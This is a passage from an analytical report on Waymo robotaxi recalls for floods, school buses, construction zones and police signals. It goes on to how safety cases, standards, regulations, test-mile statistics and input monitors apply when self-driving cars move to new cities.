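As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but did not correct the car's response to water. A burst pipe or an unexpected downpour could still put a car in the same situation.

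Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the recall report on 6 May. Five days later, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) listed the remedy as not yet supplied and required an amended report. Waymo said it was working on more software safeguards, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). Waymo had suspended its San Antonio service. When the article was published, it had resumed autonomous driving there but not customer rides.

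Flash floods are more common in San Antonio than in many other cities, but the cars' faulty response to them was not specific to San Antonio, since the recall covered cars in every city that Waymo served. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets there in November 2026. Blocking a street is usually less dangerous than driving into deep water, but it can delay emergency vehicles.

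Five days after Campbell's report, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service before another storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause was sensible, since the city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, but it also suggests that Waymo still relied heavily on keeping its cars away from floods.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car passed close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

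Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The fault then developed in three steps:

1. The car stopped or slowed for the school bus.
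2. The system wrongly concluded that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to get out of the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm extended.

As in San Antonio, the car had responded to the hazard at first, so it had detected the bus. It mispredicted what the bus would do and wrongly ranked the risk of blocking it above the duty to wait.

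The same software ran across the fleet, and school buses with stop arms operate throughout the United States, so the fault wasn't specific to Austin or Atlanta. Incidents may have come to light in those cities partly because people recorded them. In Austin, for example, school buses carry cameras that film passing cars.

Waymo had opened both cities to the public before the August release introduced the fault, so only tests of that release, not the entry tests, could have caught it. The fault was also rare. Waymo counted 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles, based on the fleet's average of about 2 million miles a week. Not every violation leads to a citation, but a few weeks of test drives could easily have missed the problem.

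Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. In December, it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported that the behavior had caused no collisions. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

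The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

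Five human drivers made the same mistake and passed the bus. But the case also shows that asking a remote operator for help can make a car less safe, because this car had stopped correctly before the operator answered. Waymo plans to use remote operators in London too, where they will need to know British signals. A developer could test operators with recorded scenes before launch and measure how often they give a dangerous answer. It could also program the car to stay stopped whenever its sensors still suggest an active school bus, whatever the operator says.

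In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

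NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. Some may have resulted from remote assistance, as on 12 January, and others from a fault that the update did not correct. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing, so outsiders can't calculate whether the rate fell.

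Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If that is true, the cars have probably improved, since this period includes parts of two school terms. But the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count from bus cameras would be, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act on it.

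### Closed lanes and police signals

The clearest evidence of a recognition problem comes from failures at freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active roadworks. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

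Phoenix and San Francisco are among the cities where Waymo has the most experience, so unfamiliar streets can't explain these failures. Detailed maps may even make such errors more likely if the planner gives more weight to the stored lane than to the cones in front of the car. The seven events in one day also show how a fault can repeat across a fleet, since cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at confusing cones, where human drivers might each respond differently.

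Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and finished updating them by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, raised the priority of these zones relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures, because a camera may detect a closure sign too late for the car to take another exit.

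These changes did not solve the problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). According to ABC News, three cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles forming a rolling blockade. Waymo replied that safety was fundamental to its work and that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped using freeways in all its markets, although the order applied only to California.

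Waymo then announced two more recalls (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, after cars entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The hand-signal problem is particularly relevant to London, since British police use their own signals and an American-trained system may not recognize all of them. If the cars sometimes fail to follow police signals even in the United States, tests in London need to cover officers in different uniforms, in poor light and partly hidden by traffic.

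### Waymo's safety record

In its London post, Waymo reports that over 170 million driverless miles in the United States, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. By August 2026, its cars had driven more than 350 million kilometres (about 217 million miles), and Waymo reported a serious-injury crash rate one-sixteenth of the human rate, or 94 percent lower. It also reported one-fourteenth of the human rate for crashes that injure pedestrians and one-sixth for those that injure cyclists.

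These are company claims, and they rest on few serious crashes. Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days while driving just over 4 million miles a week. Together with the 92 percent reduction, this implies that human drivers would have had about 40 such crashes over the 170 million miles, and that Waymo had about three. That difference is convincing for the fleet as a whole if the comparison with human drivers is fair, but three crashes are far too few to show whether Waymo is equally safe in each city.

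Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on when Waymo's cars drive. If Waymo suspends service during storms and human drivers keep going, its average will look better even if its cars are no safer in the same weather. To remove this advantage, those periods would have to be excluded from the human rate.

Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described here. The school-bus violations that led to the 2025 recall, the San Antonio flood and the November freeway incidents injured nobody. But in one incident under investigation, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle some situations worse. To find those situations, regulators rely on records the operator doesn't control, such as bus cameras, police reports and complaints from residents.

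## What must be shown before a model is used in a new place?

Before a model drives in a new place, its developer needs to show how the place differs from the training data and why the car can handle each difference. For each difference, the developer can offer test evidence, restrict where or when the car drives, or add a monitor that detects the problem on the road. Current standards and rules require much of this argument and call for representative data, but don't specify how much. Ordinary test drives aren't enough evidence on their own, because 50,000 miles without a serious error are still compatible with a rate of almost 60 such errors per million miles.

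### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The draft United Nations rules for automated driving build it from claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. For example, a developer might claim that its car detects cyclists in Munich at night. The evidence could be the miss rate on recordings from Munich, and the argument would explain why those recordings include enough streets, cyclists and kinds of lighting.

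For a move to a new city, the developer has to do four things:

1. Describe the operational design domain (ODD) in the new city, including roads, weather, light, road users, signs and traffic rules.
2. List the differences between this description and the data used to train and test the model so far.
3. Cover each difference with test evidence, a restriction or a monitor.
4. Explain why the list is unlikely to have missed anything important.

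The table shows part of such a case for an invented move from Phoenix to Canberra.

| Difference | Test evidence | Possible restriction | Possible monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic keeps left | Local drives, with wrong headings and wrong-side plans counted separately | Only streets with a checked lane map | Compare the map's lane directions with the movement of traffic |
| Kangaroos | Recorded encounters at known distances, including jumps | No roads near bushland at dusk or dawn | Compare camera distances with radar or LiDAR |
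| Winter fog | Recordings in real fog, scored by visibility | No service below a set visibility | Measure visibility while driving |
| Australian signs | Every sign on the official list, at the distance the car needs | No roads with signs that the model fails to read | Compare detected speed limits with the map |

Some restrictions on driving work only if the car or its operator can detect the restricted condition. A developer who rules out driving in thick fog, for example, has to show that one of them will detect the fog in time. Restrictions by street or hour are easier to enforce because the car already tracks its position and the time.

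The hardest thing to show is that the list of differences between the old and new places is complete, since developers can't test for a difference they haven't noticed. Manual drives and local crash records can add to the list. A developer can also check whether the list is still growing. If the last 5,000 miles of manual driving revealed ten new kinds of sign or vehicle, the next 5,000 will probably reveal more.

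### What the standards require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, because either the specification or the performance is inadequate. For example, a specification for Canberra is inadequate if it omits kangaroos, and performance is inadequate if the specification includes them but the detector still misses one. ISO marked this edition for revision in October 2025.

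The ISO 34503 standard provides a common structure for describing an operational design domain, with categories for the road environment, the weather and light, and moving road users. This helps a developer compare two cities item by item, but it doesn't determine how many recordings each item needs.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals mainly with machine learning. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British Standards Institution, sets out the specification's main requirements. Developers must look for dataset shortcomings that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and counter each one. They must also report any part of the input space where the model does not meet its requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and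 colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to collecting, labelling, selecting and maintaining data.

Hawkins's example is a traffic-sign detector for British roads. Its images must be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera, but the example gives no way to measure this. The data are about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 classes of sign. To meet the requirement for British signs, the example removes images of signs that Britain doesn't use, but it describes no step for adding British signs that Germany lacks.

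In the example, data from a different camera is also accepted because the two cameras have the same resolution and perform comparably. The check leaves out the camera's mounting position, although the requirement covers it and a change of height can shift distance estimates by several metres. Hawkins's example is a simplified illustration, not a finished safety case, but it shows how easily a developer could judge data from another country to be representative.

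A developer entering a new country should count the signs that a model misses in every image, as well as measuring the share of images in which it detects a sign. The British detector must find stop signs in 95 percent of the images taken within 80 metres of one. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 5.8 seconds, and at 30 images a second its camera takes about 170 images of the sign. Missing 5 percent of these images would do little harm if the errors fell at random. But a model could also reach 95 percent by detecting 19 out of 20 signs in all their images and the other sign in none, perhaps because of its unfamiliar design.

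UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. It sets no pass mark, so the developer must justify how much evidence is enough.

### What European, British and UN rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU. The manufacturer must state the system's operational design domain (ODD), including the countries or areas, road types and weather in which it works. The car must detect when it reaches the limits of its ODD and bring itself to a safe stop.

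The car must recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and road type. The list doesn't include local vehicle types, sign designs or animals, so a car could correctly detect that it is inside its operational design domain (ODD) and still meet objects its model has never learned. The manufacturer has to cover these objects through test scenarios instead.

The manufacturer must convince the approval authority that the car would remain under safe control in any untested condition that could occur in its operational design domain (ODD). The authority checks for "reasonable coverage" of scenarios, which the regulation does not define numerically. The manufacturer also has to show that the car adds no risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a low overall crash rate can't make up for poor behaviour at roadworks.

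Robotaxis in the EU also remain limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for larger numbers only for automated valet parking. The limit restricts how many cars can repeat the same error, though it doesn't make any individual car safer.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard and ties a vehicle's authorisation to particular locations and circumstances. It doesn't specify how many test miles or images are needed for a new city.

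In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which include common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One part, a draft regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force and will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Mutual recognition makes the description of the place especially important, because an authority in one country may rely on evidence gathered in another. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, explains with examples how to apply the rules, including those on operational design domains (ODDs).

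### What test miles can prove

Suppose an event has a probability p in each trial, and a developer observes none in n independent trials. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Rates above the bound would have produced at least one event in more than 95 percent of such tests. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test doesn't show that it is.

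| Evidence without a single event | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 50,000 miles | 60 events per million miles |
| 1 million miles | 3 events per million miles |
| 300 animal encounters | 1% of animals missed |
| 3,000 animal encounters | 0.1% of animals missed |
| 30 million hours | 1 event per 10 million hours |

The last row matches the one numerical safety target in the EU regulation. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours. At an average speed of 15 miles per hour, 30 million hours is 450 million miles, more than twice the distance Waymo's whole fleet had driven by August 2026, so no operator could demonstrate this rate by driving in a new city before launch.

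A single serious error in n miles raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7 / n. One error in 50,000 miles would therefore be consistent with a rate of up to 95 per million miles. After fixing the error, a developer can't simply count the earlier miles as evidence for the new software, because it may behave differently.

Waymo received about one school-bus citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had a 96 percent chance of producing no citations.

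When the danger is known, counting encounters is more efficient than counting miles. If a car met a kangaroo once every 1,000 miles, 300 encounters would take 300,000 miles of ordinary driving. A team recording near a nature reserve at dusk could collect them much sooner. The developer has to define a miss in advance, for instance as any animal the model hasn't detected by the time the car must start braking. Even a 1 percent bound on the miss rate may be too weak, because a fleet with 10,000 encounters a year could miss as many as 100 animals.

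The encounters must also be independent, and 300 images of one kangaroo count as roughly one encounter. If a team records groups of m similar encounters, a standard correction from survey statistics is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 300 encounters come from 30 evenings with ten each, and the correlation is 0.5 because the light, road and animals are similar on any one evening. The effective number is then 300 / 5.5, or about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent.

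### How the cases multiply

A miss rate of 1 percent averaged over all conditions can hide a much higher rate in one of them. Suppose a developer distinguishes five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, six road types and eight kinds of road user. This gives

5 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 960 combinations.

To show that the miss rate is no higher than 1 percent in every combination, the developer would need 300 encounters in each, or 288,000 in total, without a miss. Testing clean and dirty cameras separately would double the total.

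Hawkins's traffic-sign example has the same problem. It varies six conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Three of these have four levels and three have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some can't occur, and data are required only for the "viable" ones. If all were viable, the 52,000 images would average 30 per combination. The fifth of the images set aside for internal testing would average only six, and six images without an error would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 39 percent. If the combinations were also split by the 43 classes of sign, the whole dataset would average less than one image per case.

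Real images are also unevenly spread. Hawkins describes a shortage of images with heavy rain, which the developer fills with synthetic ones. The final tests also use synthetic haze, and the chosen model meets the required 0.9 mAP up to half of the maximum haze. Synthetic weather, including this haze, can't replace real recordings.

Testing every pair of conditions takes far less work than testing every combination. In the example with 960 combinations, 48 well-chosen cases could be enough, since there are 6 × 8 pairs of road type and road user. But this method can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together, such as a cyclist, a wet road and darkness. A developer could cover all pairs first, then add combinations that are common locally, are especially dangerous, or have been difficult for the model elsewhere.

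### How far evidence from old cities counts

Requiring operators to gather all their evidence again in each city would waste good evidence, because the brakes, the computers and much of the software stay the same, and most driving consists of following lanes, stopping at lights and avoiding ordinary cars and pedestrians. A system with millions of miles of good driving elsewhere is clearly a better candidate than one with none.

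The objection is that those miles say little about the things that are new. An invented example shows how strong this objection is. A robotaxi has one serious error per million miles in its old cities. In the new city, 98 percent of the driving is similar and 2 percent involves unfamiliar situations. The overall rate is

new rate = 0.98 × familiar rate + 0.02 × unfamiliar rate.

The developer drives 50,000 ordinary miles in the new city without an error. Only 1,000 of them involve unfamiliar situations, so the upper bound there is 3 / 1,000, or 3,000 errors per million miles. These situations make up 2% of the miles, so they add 60 errors per million miles to the overall bound. That bound is as high as it would be without the excellent record from the old cities.

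If the developer drives all 50,000 test miles in the unfamiliar situations, the bound for them falls to 60 per million miles. That contributes only 1.2 to the overall rate, and adding about 1 for the familiar driving gives a total of just over 2. The same number of test miles has lowered the bound by a factor of almost 30. Old evidence is therefore useful mainly because it lets a developer concentrate testing on the unfamiliar situations.

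This argument assumes that the familiar 98 percent is as safe as before and that the list of unfamiliar situations is complete. Counting each old mile as a fraction of a new one doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends almost entirely on that fraction, which nobody has measured. With 100 million event-free miles elsewhere and 50,000 in the new city, a weight of 1 percent gives an upper bound of about 3 events per million miles, while a weight of 0.01 percent gives 50.

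A developer can test whether driving in familiar conditions stays as safe by comparing matched scenes from the original city and the new one. The developer runs the same software and sensors in both cities and pairs scenes with similar weather, light, road type, traffic and distance to each object. If the model misses pedestrians equally often in both sets, the evidence on pedestrians from the original city deserves more weight. If it misses more in the new city, clothing, backgrounds or street layout may matter more than the developer assumed.

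Comparing a model's performance in the old and new places requires many scenes. Suppose the model misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in the old city and 35 of 1,000 in the new one. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.9 points. The developer would know that the model probably performs worse in the new city, but not whether the difference is negligible or serious.

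The Kirkland results described earlier come close to a matched comparison. The LiDAR detector found vehicles almost as well in dry Kirkland as in California and Arizona, which supports applying evidence about vehicle detection from those states to Kirkland in dry weather. The results don't support doing the same in rain, or for pedestrians, whom the dry test did not score.

Matched scenes can't show how a car will handle things that have no counterpart in the old city, such as kangaroos when a car moves from Phoenix to Canberra. For these, a developer needs direct evidence from the new place or a restriction that avoids them. Evidence from old cities is also less useful if the car changes. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer has to notify the authority of any change to the sensors or their installation, and the authority must assess it.

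### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

An input monitor estimates how unusual each image is compared with the training data. It could detect some differences that the developer failed to list. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors built on vision foundation models, which are large image models trained on broad collections of data. The monitors work in four steps:

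1. The foundation model converts each training image into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers that describe its content and appearance.
2. A second model learns how densely the training images fill each part of this feature space.
3. The monitor computes the density at the features of a new image. A low density means that few training images were similar.
4. It flags the image if the density is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, which means that 5 percent cause false alarms.

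Neither monitor needs labels for the new images or access to the perception model. One uses features from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts, and the other uses features from CLIP. Both estimate density with the same kind of model. They were trained on Cityscapes, plus clear-weather images from ACDC for the tests in real rain and snow. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar.

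| Unfamiliar images | Missed with Grounding DINO | Missed with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects lying on German roads | 16% | 37% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic rain with drops on the lens | 0% | 4% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% |

The monitors did much better than methods that rely on the perception model's own uncertainty. One such method, based on how evenly the model spreads its class probabilities, missed 88 percent of the images with objects on the road. But even the monitor based on Grounding DINO missed about one in six of those images, and more than a third of the images in real rain. It would have looked perfect if tested only on synthetic rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the synthetic images show drops on the lens, which the real ones lack.

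The perfect result for India is less useful than it looks, because a monitor that flags every image in a new city can't separate dangerous scenes from harmless ones. The Indian images also come from different cameras, so the monitor may have been responding partly to the camera rather than the place.

The researchers also tested whether unusual images cause more errors. They ran a Cityscapes-trained segmentation model on the Indian images and discarded those with the lowest familiarity scores from the monitor. The model scored 43.6 mIoU on all images, 46.9 on the more familiar half and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. The model was more accurate on familiar images, but a car would have to reject three quarters of its images to gain less than 6 points. Some of that gain may also come from simpler scenes.

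A false alarm rate of 5 percent is a serious problem. A car that checks two images a second would have 360 false alarms in an hour of driving in familiar conditions. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains an object on the road, and the monitor detects 84 percent of these. Out of 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 84 and wrongly flag almost 5,000, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

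Waiting for several alarms in a row would delay the response and remove only some false alarms, because consecutive images look alike and can trigger the same mistake. Stopping at every alarm could cause rear-end collisions. A safer design might slow the car slightly at first and stop it only if another sensor confirms the problem or the alarms persist.

False alarms are much less of a problem before launch, when a developer can run the monitor on recordings from manual drives and have people inspect the least familiar images. Some will show only unusual shadows, but others may show a vehicle, sign or road surface that belongs on the list of differences. The developer can then label those images and test the model on them before the car drives there on its own.
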